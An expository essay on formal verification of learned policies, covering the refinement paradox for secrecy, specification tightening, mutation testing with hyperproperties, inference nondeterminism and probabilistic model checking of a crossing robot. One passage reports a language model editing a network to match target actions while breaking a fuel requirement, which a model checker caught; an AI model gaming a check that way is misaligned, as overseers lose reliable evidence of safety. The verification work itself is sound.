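Suppose the robot delivers parcels whose contents are confidential. On "clear", S allows it to go or wait regardless of what it is carrying, so an onlooker who knows only S learns nothing about the parcel from the robot's answer. On the same signal, policy H makes the robot go if the parcel is valuable and wait if it isn't. S permits both answers, so H refines S, but an onlooker who knows how H works can tell which parcels are valuable. Training that rewards speed for valuable parcels could produce this leak without anyone intending it.

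A correct refinement need not preserve the security of its specification. Security researchers call this the refinement paradox, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits a 1989 paper as one of the first to show it. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives an example where narrowing a choice is enough to leak information. A program holds a secret integer h, picks any integer y and publishes l = h + y. Every value of l is compatible with every secret. A second program does the same but only picks values of y up to 9, so an observer who sees l = 20 knows that h is at least 11. The second program refines the first because it does nothing that the first could not do.

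The explanation lies in the kind of requirement that secrecy is. A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense judges each execution separately. A hyperproperty, a concept that Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced, judges a system's whole set of traces at once. For the parcels, let T be the set of pairs (h, o) that can occur on a clear reading, where h is the type of parcel and o is the answer. Secrecy then requires that

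for every (h, o) in T and every type h′, the pair (h′, o) is also in T

For S, T contains all four combinations of a valuable or ordinary parcel with "go" or "wait", and the requirement holds. For H, T contains only (valuable, go) and (ordinary, wait). It lacks (ordinary, go), so "go" reveals that the parcel is valuable. Refinement may remove traces, but this requirement needs particular traces to be present. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* gives the general reason, which is that hyperproperties are not always closed under subsets.

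*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement preserves the properties a specification describes but is not guaranteed to preserve properties of the specification itself. That is fair, since S contains no rule about parcels. But a buyer who has read S, seen that it leaks nothing and received a proof that the robot refines it could easily conclude, wrongly, that the robot leaks nothing either.

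Some hyperproperties survive refinement. Observational determinism, for example, requires all executions with the same public input to look identical to the observer, whatever the secret and however the system resolves its open choices. It forbids certain pairs of traces, and removing traces cannot create a forbidden pair, so if S has this property, every refinement of S has it too. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) calls this approach conservative because it assumes an attacker who can choose the refinement. The requirement is very restrictive for a learned policy. Whoever writes S would have to fix the answer to "clear", which removes the freedom S was meant to grant, and a language model that samples its visible words at random could not refine such a specification.

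Another reply is to replace the open choice with a probability. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) describes a program that sets a public bit by a fair coin toss, independently of a secret bit. A program that copies the secret into the public bit does not refine it, because the public bit must be equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Policy H would likewise fail a specification that required the robot to toss a coin on "clear" whatever it was carrying.

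Another option is to strengthen the refinement relation. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, pair each implementation step with either no specification step or one that has the same standing under the security policy. An unpaired step must be invisible to every observer, and a paired step may change what an observer sees only if the specification step does too. They applied the method to message passing in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs separated. With one way of sending messages, the sender could learn that the receiver's queue was full, which let the receiver signal back through a channel that the security policy prohibits. This passed ordinary refinement because the relation between the two systems compared only the messages in the queues and ignored the error flag.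 The stronger relation would suit a network with outputs that its specification leaves out, though Sun and colleagues don't count timing as something an observer can see.

### Tightening a loose specification

Loose specifications also make policies harder to train. In reinforcement learning, engineers can generate the reward from a logical specification, but a coarse one may give the learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a tool that tightens the specification when training fails. It works with specifications that link tasks such as "reach this region while staying inside that one" into a graph. Where the learned policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec tries four changes in turn: shrinking the target or the safe region, adding a waypoint, restricting the starting region, and routing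 the task through another region already in the graph.

In one test with nine rooms, the goal region included a blocked room where the agent got stuck. AutoSpec removed the part of the goal that no successful run had reached, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. On a longer task across a hundred rooms, success rose from nearly zero to about 60% with one learning algorithm. Another algorithm spread its exploration more thinly and had no successful runs at several stages, so AutoSpec could not compute a tighter specification for them.

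Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run ζ satisfying the tightened specification φᵣ also satisfies the original φ:

(ζ ⊨ φᵣ) ⇒ (ζ ⊨ φ)

This is the same inclusion used throughout refinement, but between two specifications, so any policy is at least as likely to satisfy the original specification as the tightened one. The theorem doesn't give the probability itself, which Ambadkar and colleagues estimated from 1,000 runs for each stage of the task. AutoSpec also doesn't repair an oversight in the original specification, because it removes regions where the agent fails, and a robot that has learned to cross in front of bicycles doesn't fail under a rule that allows it.

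The implication also holds for a specification that no run can satisfy. AutoSpec guards against this by training a policy on each proposed change and keeping the change only if the policy succeeds often enough. It is not guaranteed to find a useful tightening whenever one exists. For general systems with continuous states, even whether a given policy reaches a region with a given probability is undecidable, so no algorithm for finding useful tightenings can be both sound and complete.

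## Testing a policy that can act differently on the same input

Refinement requires every trace of the implementation to be a trace of the specification, but a tester running the robot sees only one trace at a time. If the robot is deterministic, one run is enough to test a given sequence of readings, because the same readings always produce the same answers. Policy C, however, may respond to the same reading differently on different runs. On an "occupied" reading it will almost certainly wait, and S permits the trace ⟨occupied, wait⟩, but the next run may produce ⟨occupied, go⟩, so one passing run doesn't show that S permits every trace C can produce from that reading.

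The tester learns more from a failing run than from a passing one, because a single trace outside traces(S) refutes refinement, however rare that trace is. Testing a nondeterministic policy is therefore a search for a failing run. Sometimes a well-chosen sequence of readings forces the fault to appear. Otherwise, the tester can only supply readings that allow the fault and wait for it to appear.

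### Potential and definite killing

Fellner, Tabaei Befrouei and Weissenbacher (2019), in *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties*, make this difference precise for mutants. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from what the original model allows. Let Out(S, x) be the set of output sequences that the original S can produce on the input sequence x, and let Out(Sᵐ, x) be the same set for the mutant Sᵐ. The mutant is potentially killable if

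Out(Sᵐ, x) ⊈ Out(S, x) for some x

and definitely killable if

Out(Sᵐ, x) ∩ Out(S, x) = ∅ for some x

An input sequence x potentially kills a mutant if at least one of the mutant's possible runs on x is one the original could not have produced, and definitely kills it if every run is. Both definitions assume that the original and the mutant accept the same input sequences. Otherwise, a mutant that refused x would have no outputs on it, so the intersection would be empty and the mutant would count as definitely killed without having produced a wrong output. Fellner and colleagues point out that modellers can easily satisfy this assumption by adding loops that ignore unspecified inputs.

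A mutant is potentially killable exactly when traces(Sᵐ) ⊈ traces(S), that is, when trace refinement fails. Fellner and colleagues call a mutant equivalent if it is not potentially killable. The name is slightly misleading, since an equivalent mutant may do less than the original, but nothing new. They also prove that every definitely killable mutant is potentially killable, and that the two notions coincide for deterministic mutants. A deterministic mutant has only one output sequence for each x, so if that sequence lies outside Out(S, x), the mutant and the original have no output sequence in common for x.

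The running example is a beverage machine whose tank holds two units of water. On a request, the machine serves coffee or tea and uses one unit, or serves nothing if the tank is empty. Either drink is allowed. A "fill" input restores the tank to two units. The test consists of three inputs: fill, request, request.

| Machine | Possible responses to the two requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | coffee or tea, then coffee or tea | |
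| Mutant that refills one unit | coffee or tea, then nothing | definitely killable |
| Mutant that refills one or two units | coffee or tea, then coffee, tea or nothing | only potentially killable |
| Mutant that serves only coffee | coffee, then coffee | equivalent |

The mutant that refills one unit always fails at the second request, whichever drink it served first. The test has to include the fill, because the tank starts with two units and the fault has no effect until someone refills it.

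The mutant that refills one or two units has six possible responses, four of which the original could also give. It could still pass a longer test, because it can add two units at every refill and behave exactly like the original. The mutant that serves only coffee passes every test, because the original may also serve coffee every time.

The robots at the crossing fall into the same three groups. A robot that always goes when the reading is "occupied" is definitely killable, because a single such reading exposes it. Policy C is only potentially killable, because on any sequence of readings it might behave just like Policy A. Policy B, which always waits, counts as equivalent.

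### Comparing runs in a formula

To generate tests automatically, Fellner and colleagues express killing a mutant as hyperproperties, which are properties of a system's whole set of traces. They use HyperLTL, a logic that can quantify over several traces in one formula, with □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". They first merge the original and the mutant into a single model with an extra variable, mut, which stays true throughout a run of the mutant and false throughout a run of the original.

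If both are deterministic, the mutant is killable when some run of the original and some run of the mutant have the same inputs but eventually differ in their outputs:

∃π ∃π′: □(¬mut_π ∧ mut_π′ ∧ in_π = in_π′) ∧ ◇(out_π ≠ out_π′)

Once the original has a choice, this formula gives the same false alarms as any direct search for a difference in outputs. Potential killing therefore requires a run of the mutant that eventually differs from every run of the original with the same inputs:

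∃π ∀π′: □mut_π ∧ (□(¬mut_π′ ∧ in_π = in_π′) → ◇(out_π ≠ out_π′))

For definite killing, the first trace only supplies the inputs. Every run of the mutant on those inputs must then differ from every run of the original on them:

∃π ∀π′ ∀π″: □¬mut_π ∧ (□(mut_π′ ∧ ¬mut_π″ ∧ in_π = in_π′ = in_π″) → ◇(out_π′ ≠ out_π″))

The last two formulas differ from the published versions only in placing the condition on mut_π outside the implication. Fellner and colleagues put it to the left of the arrow. Read literally, their formula for potential killing is then true of every model, because choosing a run of the original for π makes the left side false. Our change gives the formulas the meaning they describe.

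Changing the second quantifier from "exists" to "for all" makes the check take much more computation. With two existential quantifiers, a checker can run two copies of the model side by side and search the pairs of states. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, 2020) gives the worst-case size of this search as |K|² for a model K with |K| states. When the quantifiers are mixed, the checker may have to keep track of the whole set of states that the second run could have reached, and there are 2^|K| such sets. The worst-case size then becomes |K| · 2^|K|, which for a model with 20 states is about 21 million combinations instead of 400.

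Refinement has the same mixed form because it holds when every run of the mutant has a matching run of the original. This is the negation of potential killing. The check isn't always exponential, though. In the crossing specification and the original beverage machine, the inputs and outputs so far determine the current state, so each set the checker tracks contains only one state.

### Turning hidden choices into inputs

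In 2019, the only HyperLTL model checker that Fellner and colleagues knew of could not handle mixed quantifiers. They therefore made the models deterministic by adding an input, nd, whose value decides each choice the model leaves open. In the beverage machine, a request with nd = 0 produces coffee and a request with nd = 1 produces tea. The formula with two existential quantifiers then applies, and each pair of runs the checker finds yields a test.

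The mutant and the original receive the same value of nd. If that value selects a choice that only one of them has, the other produces no output, so the transformation can lead to a false kill. For example, when nd = 1, the original serves tea, but a mutant that serves only coffee serves nothing. The checker reports a difference, although the mutant is equivalent. In the untransformed model, the original could have matched the mutant by choosing coffee, but here nd = 1 forces it to serve tea.

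The checker can report a difference where there is none, but if it finds no difference in the transformed model, the mutant is equivalent. The transformation therefore gives a lower bound on the number of equivalent mutants. For a learned policy and a loose specification, that bound may not help much. S lets the robot go or wait on "clear", and Policy A always goes. When nd selects "wait", S waits and Policy A gives no answer, so the check reports a fault in a correct policy. The same would happen to any policy that settles a choice S leaves open, as most finished policies do.

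A genuine kill in the model may not be reproducible on the real system either. A test from the transformed model specifies values of nd as well as ordinary inputs, so it exposes the fault reliably only if the tester can impose the same choices on the system under test. Fellner and colleagues suggest adding inputs to the scheduler to control the order in which parallel processes run. A test engineer can build that into a simulator, but probably not into a sealed product. Imposing the choices also requires knowing where they are. An explicit choice between coffee and tea is easy to find in a model, but variables that the model leaves undetermined are hard to identify automatically.

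Fellner and colleagues tried the method on 16 deterministic hardware designs written in Verilog and 76 models written in the modelling language SMV, some of which may be nondeterministic. For each mutant, a model checker ran for up to an hour to find a killing test or prove that none existed. On average, the tests killed 56.8% of a Verilog model's mutants and 64.8% of an SMV model's. Most of the survivors could not have been killed by any test, because the checker proved about a third of all mutants in each group equivalent. The SMV score may also include some of the false kills described above.

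A separate experiment used a car alarm model. The method produced 61 tests from an SMV version of the alarm, and a different tool, MoMuT, ran them against 439 mutants of a version written in another modelling language. The tests killed 91% of those mutants, but only 61.7% of the 3,057 mutants of the SMV version. For the remaining SMV mutants, the search reached its limit of 100 steps without finding a test or proving the mutant equivalent.

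The 91% suggests that tests made from one set of small faults also catch faults of a different kind. But mutation testing assumes that programs are nearly correct and that tests which catch simple errors also catch complex ones. Nobody writes a learned policy line by line, so its errors may not resemble a programmer's mistakes. Mutating the specification can still show a tester which wrong behaviours to look for, such as going on "occupied", but the share of mutants that the tests kill doesn't estimate the share of a network's faults that they would catch.

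### Tools that handle mixed quantifiers

Later tools made the transformation unnecessary for checking models. Hsu and colleagues' HyperQube translates the question into a quantified Boolean formula that covers runs up to a fixed number of steps. It found a suitable run of the mutant when given the formula for potential killing and the beverage machine. This bounded search can find a violation, but it often can't prove that none exists, because a longer run might contain one.

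*AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) removed this limitation for finite models. The tool gives an answer for any combination of quantifiers if it has enough time and memory. It eliminates the quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. At each change between "exists" and "for all", it must build an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences the previous one rejected, which can take exponential time and memory. For the outermost change, the tool can instead check whether one set of traces is contained in another, the same kind of question as in trace refinement. Checkers for this problem can often answer it without building the whole automaton.

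*OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) made this approach faster and compared its tool with others on 120 benchmarks. Six of them test whether small mutants are potentially or definitely killable, and the new tool solved each in under half a second. The full comparison is more relevant to certification. OmegaHyper solved 37 benchmarks that none of the bounded tools could, and 34 of those required a proof that no run of a given kind exists. Proving refinement likewise requires showing that no run violates the specification. The bounded tools solved four benchmarks that OmegaHyper could not, all very large models with short counterexamples. It therefore makes sense to run a bounded tool first to look for faults, and a complete one if it finds none.

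### How many runs are enough

These tools all need a model. A tester who has only the running system, and cannot control its choices, depends on the assumption, mentioned earlier for ioco, that a nondeterministic system will eventually show every behaviour it is capable of if it is run often enough. In general, no number of runs is guaranteed to be enough, because nondeterminism has no probabilities attached.

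Policy C's lapses do have a probability, 0.001, so if they are independent, the chance of seeing none in n visits to an occupied crossing is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 visits, this is about 0.37. More than a third of testers who watched the robot a thousand times would therefore see nothing wrong. To see the fault with 95% probability, a tester needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

which means 2,995 visits. For a small probability p, the number is roughly 3/p, so a lapse with a probability of one in a billion would require about three billion visits.

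In practice, the tester doesn't know p and has to infer it from the test results. A robot that lapsed on three in every thousand occupied readings would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 visits without a fault. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean record of 1,000 visits therefore rules out only lapse rates above about 0.003.

The calculation holds only if the visits are independent. If the beverage machine decides whether to refill one or two units by a fair coin toss, five rounds of the test expose it with probability 31/32, or about 97%. But if the amount depends on the water pressure in the building, and the pressure is high whenever the tester is at work, the machine will pass every time, and a thousand runs will provide no more evidence than one. The tester can't judge whether repeated runs are evidence without knowing why the system varies.

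### Why learned policies vary

Researchers have measured this variation mostly in language models. The most familiar source is deliberate sampling, controlled by a setting called temperature. At high temperatures, the model often chooses less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, but answers still varied in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with twelve configurations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that output lengths in that experiment differed by up to 9,000 tokens, and that reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

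A common explanation for different outputs on the same input is rounding combined with an unpredictable order of additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this incomplete, citing 2025 work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's arithmetic, can be repeatable for inputs of a fixed size. The variation users see often comes from changes in the server's batch size.

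The server's output can therefore be a deterministic function of the whole batch and still look nondeterministic to each user, who sees only one request. The rest of the batch is a hidden input, like Fellner and colleagues' variable nd. The server's operator could control it, but an outside tester cannot. It also breaks the independence that the calculation for Policy C relied on. If a fault appears only in large batches, 3,000 runs at night, when traffic is low, may never trigger it, even if it is common at midday.

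Besides batching, *Stochastic CHAOS* lists the chip model, its driver version and software library updates as causes of varying results, and notes that a new version of the machine-learning framework can change results even with the same random seed. These causes tend to change results between installations rather than between requests, so repeating a test on a single machine would not reveal them.

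Numerical variation can matter at higher temperatures too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in a model's token probabilities, whether or not the most probable token changes. For a policy like C, a lapse rate measured on one server might therefore not hold exactly on another.

Commercial language models can give different outputs for the same input mainly because they process each request in a batch with other users' requests. A small network that runs alone on a robot's own chip doesn't have this problem, but a new chip or an updated library could still change its output.

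### What seeds and numerical kernels restore

A program that samples at random usually gets its random numbers from a generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Fixing the seed therefore removes the variation due to sampling, but only if the model's probabilities also stay the same. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in the other. Suppose the program chooses "know" whenever the random number is below that probability. If the generator produces 0.48, the first run continues with "know" and the second with another token.

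At temperature zero, nothing is sampled, so the seed has no effect, and removing the remaining variation requires changing the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which process each request the same way regardless of what else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with these kernels, a model with about eight billion parameters gave bit-identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. The kernels added about 61.5% computing overhead, which another team later reduced to about 34%. Another system, LLM-42, generates text normally, then verifies it and redoes any part that fails. It verifies only the requests that need repeatable output, so its overhead depends on how many there are.

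Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, a system that also removes this difference by using only arithmetic operations that a common standard defines exactly. An operator would need something similar to keep a test result valid after a hardware upgrade.

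Repeatability lets an engineer replay a failing run exactly and find out what went wrong. Because the policy is now deterministic, potential and definite killing are also the same, so each combination of input sequence and seed needs only one run.

However, the seed is now part of the input. With a fixed seed, Policy C lapses at the same visits in every run. If the first lapse is at the 412th visit, a test of 400 visits will pass no matter how often the tester repeats it. If the robot goes into service with the same seed and starts from the same point in the random sequence, that result is accurate for its first 400 visits, but the robot will go in front of a car at the 412th. If it starts each day with a new seed, the tester has to vary the seed too, and needs 2,995 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

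## Policies that choose actions by probability

Policy C fails refinement because it can answer "go" to an "occupied" reading, however rarely it does so. Neural policies that sample their actions usually fail for the same reason. The network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_a is the score of action a, its probability is

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

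where the sum runs over all actions b. The exponential of any number is positive, so every action has a positive probability in every state. If the network scores "wait" 6.9 points above "go" on an occupied reading, the robot goes with a probability of about 0.001, as Policy C does. Further training might widen the gap to 20 points and lower the probability to about two in a billion, but no finite gap makes it zero.

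If refinement checking ignores probabilities, a softmax policy can take any action at any time. It refines a specification only if the specification allows all of its actions in every state the system can reach. The check therefore gives the same result for a carefully trained network and one with random weights.

### Masking, and taking the most likely action

One solution is to remove forbidden actions before the robot samples. Action masking does this by replacing each forbidden action's score with negative infinity, whose exponential is zero. In an example with three actions from *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), masking one action leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Programmers sometimes use a large negative number instead of negative infinity. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces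 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the resulting probability only "virtually zero", although in 32-bit arithmetic the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to exactly zero.

Masking "go" on every occupied reading turns Policy C into Policy A. The same mask would make an untrained network just as safe, so the proof of refinement concerns the mask and doesn't depend on the network's weights. Masking is probably the best solution for a rule as simple as the one at the crossing. Other rules are harder to enforce this way. A robot halfway across the road may have no safe action left, so the mask would have to block the step that took it there. A language-model agent produces its commands token by token, and whether a command is forbidden may depend on all of its tokens together.

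The mask also has to stay in place after training. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows that masking sets the gradient for a forbidden action's score to zero. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network, so it never directly lowers the score for going in front of a car. If someone later removes the mask, the robot may often go in front of cars.

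Engineers can also make the robot always take its most likely action. This also turns Policy C into Policy A, but in general it produces a different policy, which may be better or worse. For example, a robot that has a 0.4 probability of going on each clear reading will usually cross within a few readings. If it always takes the more likely action, it waits forever, like Policy B.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained a neural policy for each of three simple games and computed how each would perform under both rules.

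| Game and event | Most likely action | Sampled action |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken gets across a busy road | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Crazy Climber: collision with a falling object, at any time | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In the first two games, it made no difference whether the network took its most likely action or sampled one. In Crazy Climber, the same network never collides if it takes its most likely action but is certain to collide eventually if it samples. A proof about one rule therefore does not apply to a robot that uses the other. Designers may also want to keep the randomness. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention that it can help a policy cope with an adversary or with an environment it observes only partly.

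### Markov decision processes

Keeping the probabilities requires a model that can represent them, such as a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states with a start state, a finite set of actions and, for each state s and each action a available in s, a probability distribution Tr(s, a) over the next state. The choice of action is left open, and the next state is then drawn at random from Tr(s, a).

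A policy settles the open choices. If it takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a|s) · Tr(s, a)(s′)

The result is a Markov chain, in which each state has exactly one distribution over next states. Suppose measurements of traffic at the crossing show that one reading in four is "occupied", whatever came before. After an occupied reading, a robot with Policy C goes in front of a car with probability 0.001. It waits and then reads "clear" with probability 0.999 × 0.75 = 0.74925, or waits and then reads "occupied" again with probability 0.24975.

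If nobody has measured the traffic, the modeller can specify which readings are possible without assigning them probabilities. Fixing the policy then still leaves a Markov decision process, in which the remaining choices are between possible readings. The relevant number is the highest probability of a violation over all the ways those choices could be made.

### Matching probabilities with a specification

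Ordinary simulation matches each step of the implementation with a step of the specification. When a step leads to a distribution over states, the distributions have to match as well. Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues (2008), in *Flow Faster*, give the standard definition. A distribution μ in I matches a distribution μ′ in S, under a relation R, if there is a way to divide the probability among pairs of states, with a share Δ(p, q) for each pair, such that:

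- Δ(p, q) is positive only if R pairs p with q.
- For each state p of I, its shares add up to μ(p).
- For each state q of S, its shares add up to μ′(q).

R is a strong simulation if paired states have the same labels and, whenever I can move to a distribution by some event, S can move to a matching distribution by the same event.

This is too strict for many learned policies. The crossing specification has two options on "clear", going for certain and waiting for certain, and a robot that goes 70% of the time matches neither. Probabilistic simulation solves this by letting the specification mix its options, here in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3. Zhang and colleagues note that both relations preserve the probabilistic counterpart of safety properties. For example, if S guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most 0.01, so does every I that S simulates. They also give polynomial-time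 algorithms for checking both relations.

Policy C still fails, because no mixture of the specification's options on "occupied" includes "go". It can pass only if the specification permits a failure rate. *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991) introduced specifications whose steps carry sets of allowed probabilities, usually intervals. *Consistency for Parametric Interval Markov Chains* (Delahaye, 2015) gives the example of a drinks machine that must deliver tea with probability at least 0.5 and coffee with probability at most 0.5, and may deliver nothing with probability at most 0.1.

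For the crossing, let the specification permit "go" on at most two in every thousand occupied readings.

| Reading | Answer | Permitted probability | Policy A | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | go | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| clear | wait | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| occupied | go | 0 to 0.002 | 0 | 0.001 |
| occupied | wait | 0.998 to 1 | 1 | 0.999 |

The check for Policy C pairs each state of the Markov chain with the specification's state for the same reading or answer. Delahaye's definition requires paired states to have the same labels and the probabilities of matching steps to lie in the specification's intervals. After "occupied", 0.001 lies between 0 and 0.002, and 0.999 lies between 0.998 and 1. After "clear", the specification allows any probabilities. It doesn't restrict the traffic either, so the interval for each reading is 0 to 1, which contains both 0.75 and 0.25. After each answer,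 both systems return with probability 1 to waiting for a reading. Policy C therefore satisfies the specification. A robot that tosses a fair coin on every occupied reading does not, because 0.5 is outside both intervals for "occupied".

Several steps of the implementation can count towards one step of the specification. If standing still and stepping back both count as waiting, a robot that stands still with probability 0.6 and steps back with probability 0.399 waits with probability 0.999 and passes. But the interval applies in each state separately, so a robot that lapses at a rate of 0.0001 with a full battery and 0.01 with a low one fails, even if its battery is so rarely low that its overall rate stays below 0.002.

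Jonsson and Larsen say that one such specification refines another if every process that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A specification that permits a rate of up to 0.001 therefore refines one that permits up to 0.002. An impossible specification refines every specification, because no process satisfies it. Someone could write one by accident, for instance by limiting "go" to 0.002 and "wait" to 0.99, which can't add up to 1. *Consistency and refinement for Interval Markov Chains* (2012) shows that an algorithm can detect such mistakes in polynomial time.

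### From one visit to a lifetime

An interval limits the probability of a lapse at a single visit. A robot with a lapse rate of p lapses at least once in n independent occupied readings with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the same calculation as for test runs. Over 10,000 such readings, Policy C has a probability of about 0.99995 of going in front of a car at least once, and does so ten times on average. Yet its lapse rate is well within the specified interval. To keep the probability of any lapse over 10,000 readings below 1%, the specification would have to limit the rate to about one in a million.

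The formula also gives an upper bound when the visits aren't independent, as long as the chance of a lapse at each visit is at most p, whatever happened earlier. The interval specification guarantees this because it applies in every state. A proof about single steps therefore bounds the risk over a whole lifetime of a chosen length. The network that scored "wait" 20 points above "go" would have a risk of about one in 50,000 over the same 10,000 readings, a large improvement that trace refinement can't detect.

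Without a time limit, even that network fails. In a finite Markov chain, if a violation remains possible from every state the system can reach, it eventually happens with probability 1. This is probably why the sampled Crazy Climber policy had a collision probability of exactly 1, since Gross and Spieker set no time limit for that game. A useful safety requirement for a policy that samples with softmax needs to specify both a probability and a time limit.

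### Computing the probability from the chain

When the environment has a finite model with known probabilities, a probabilistic model checker can compute the risk directly. The requirement is usually a formula of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts bounds on the probabilities of events. An example is

P≥0.99(¬violation U crossed)

which requires the robot, with probability at least 0.99, to avoid a violation until it has crossed. Let x be the probability that Policy C manages this at the crossing where one reading in four is "occupied". The robot crosses at once if the first reading is "clear". Otherwise it has to wait without lapsing and is then back where it started, so

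x = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.999 × x, which gives x ≈ 0.9997

Policy A has a probability of 1 and Policy B has a probability of 0. The formula therefore rejects the robot that never crosses, although the plain safety rule accepted it.

A model checker solves equations of this kind for every state of the chain. The tool COOL-MC builds the chain by running the network at the start state, adding the states that can follow, and repeating this for each new state. The model checker Storm then computes the probability. COOL-MC runs the network without analysing its weights, so the method works for networks of any size, and the main limit is the number of reachable states. Gross and Spieker also require states and actions to be discrete and the policy to act on the current state alone. If the environment model is right, the answer is exact up to a small numerical error.

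Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used these tools to check networks whose weights two large language models had written directly, without training. In all 18 runs, across three environments, the first version of the network already achieved the highest probability that any policy could. In a harder test with a requirement about fuel reserves, all six runs ended with a network that met it. In one of these runs, the language model had edited the network to agree with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met the fuel requirement, which shows why the check is needed. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the network met the requirement again.

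Gross's networks always take the action with the highest score, so the softmax problem doesn't arise. They can still choose an action that is unavailable in the current state. If they do, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The proof covers the network together with this substitution, so it applies to the deployed program only if that program makes the same substitution.

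Researchers have also applied the method to language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the language model as a policy that picks an action from the current state, and checks the resulting chain with Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a chain from a model's token probabilities. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, which makes following all possible continuations impractical, so the paper's method discards those below a threshold. A theorem bounds the resulting error. For a safety claim, the cautious choice is to assume that all the discarded probability leads to a violation.

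### Bounding the probabilities over whole regions

A robot that measures its speed and position has too many possible states to run the network on each one. Bacci and Parker group the states into regions and bound what the network can do in each region:

1. They start with a region containing all possible starting states.
2. An optimisation program finds the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action anywhere in the region. These limits yield an interval for each action's probability.
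3. If an interval is too wide, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation for each part.
4. It then computes where each action can lead from there, and continues for a fixed number of steps.

Suppose that, for some group of occupied readings, the score for "go" always lies between −1 and 0 and the score for "wait" between 7 and 8. The gap is then between 7 and 9 points, so the probability of "go" lies between about 0.00012 and 0.00091. This is within the limit of 0.002 for every reading in the group, including readings on which nobody has run the network.

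The result is a Markov decision process with intervals in place of probabilities. Bacci and Parker prove that its worst-case probability of failure is at least as high as the real system's, so it can serve as the intermediate model M in stepwise refinement. The proof assumes that the environment's equations are known and that the policy's choices are the only source of randomness.

They tested the method on networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. For a paddle that must keep a ball bouncing, they proved a failure probability of 0 over 20 steps. For a car that must not hit the one ahead, the bound over seven steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape of the regions and how finely the program split them. The lowest bound took about two and a half hours to compute. All of these bounds are valid for the same problem, so a high one may reflect a coarse calculation rather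 than a dangerous car. For balancing a pendulum, the method reached six steps, with a bound of 0.057. These periods are very short compared with a robot's working life.

### Estimating the probability from samples

Statistical verification replaces the analysis with many independent runs of the policy, usually in a simulator. It needs no access to the network's weights and works for complicated environments, but its conclusion holds only with a certain confidence.

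Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, trained controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a four-rotor drone. Each run began from a random state in a chosen region and lasted a fixed period. They wanted 99% confidence that the probability of a violation was at most 1%. This takes 459 runs without a violation, by the calculation used earlier for Policy C. Their controllers passed, but four kinds of controller trained by standard reinforcement learning all failed, with estimated violation rates of 2.6% to 13.7% for the cart and 5.3% to 47.6% for the drone.

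Their controllers passed in regions about 6 times as large for the cart, and 224 times as large for the drone, as the regions where a simpler controller was proved safe. But the two guarantees differ, since a violation probability of 1% per run still allows a 63% chance of at least one violation in a hundred runs.

The guarantee also holds only for the conditions from which the runs were drawn. Curcio and colleagues trained their controllers in stages, enlarging the region each time. The drone controllers from the first stage passed the statistical check on the initial region, but none completed a flight course in a more realistic simulator.

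Sampling is harder when a policy has a memory, because the tester also has to know which memory states can occur. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) run the trained policy to collect realistic memory states, then estimate how often it misbehaves, with a bound on the statistical error. This avoids the overly pessimistic results of methods that allow for memory states the policy never reaches.

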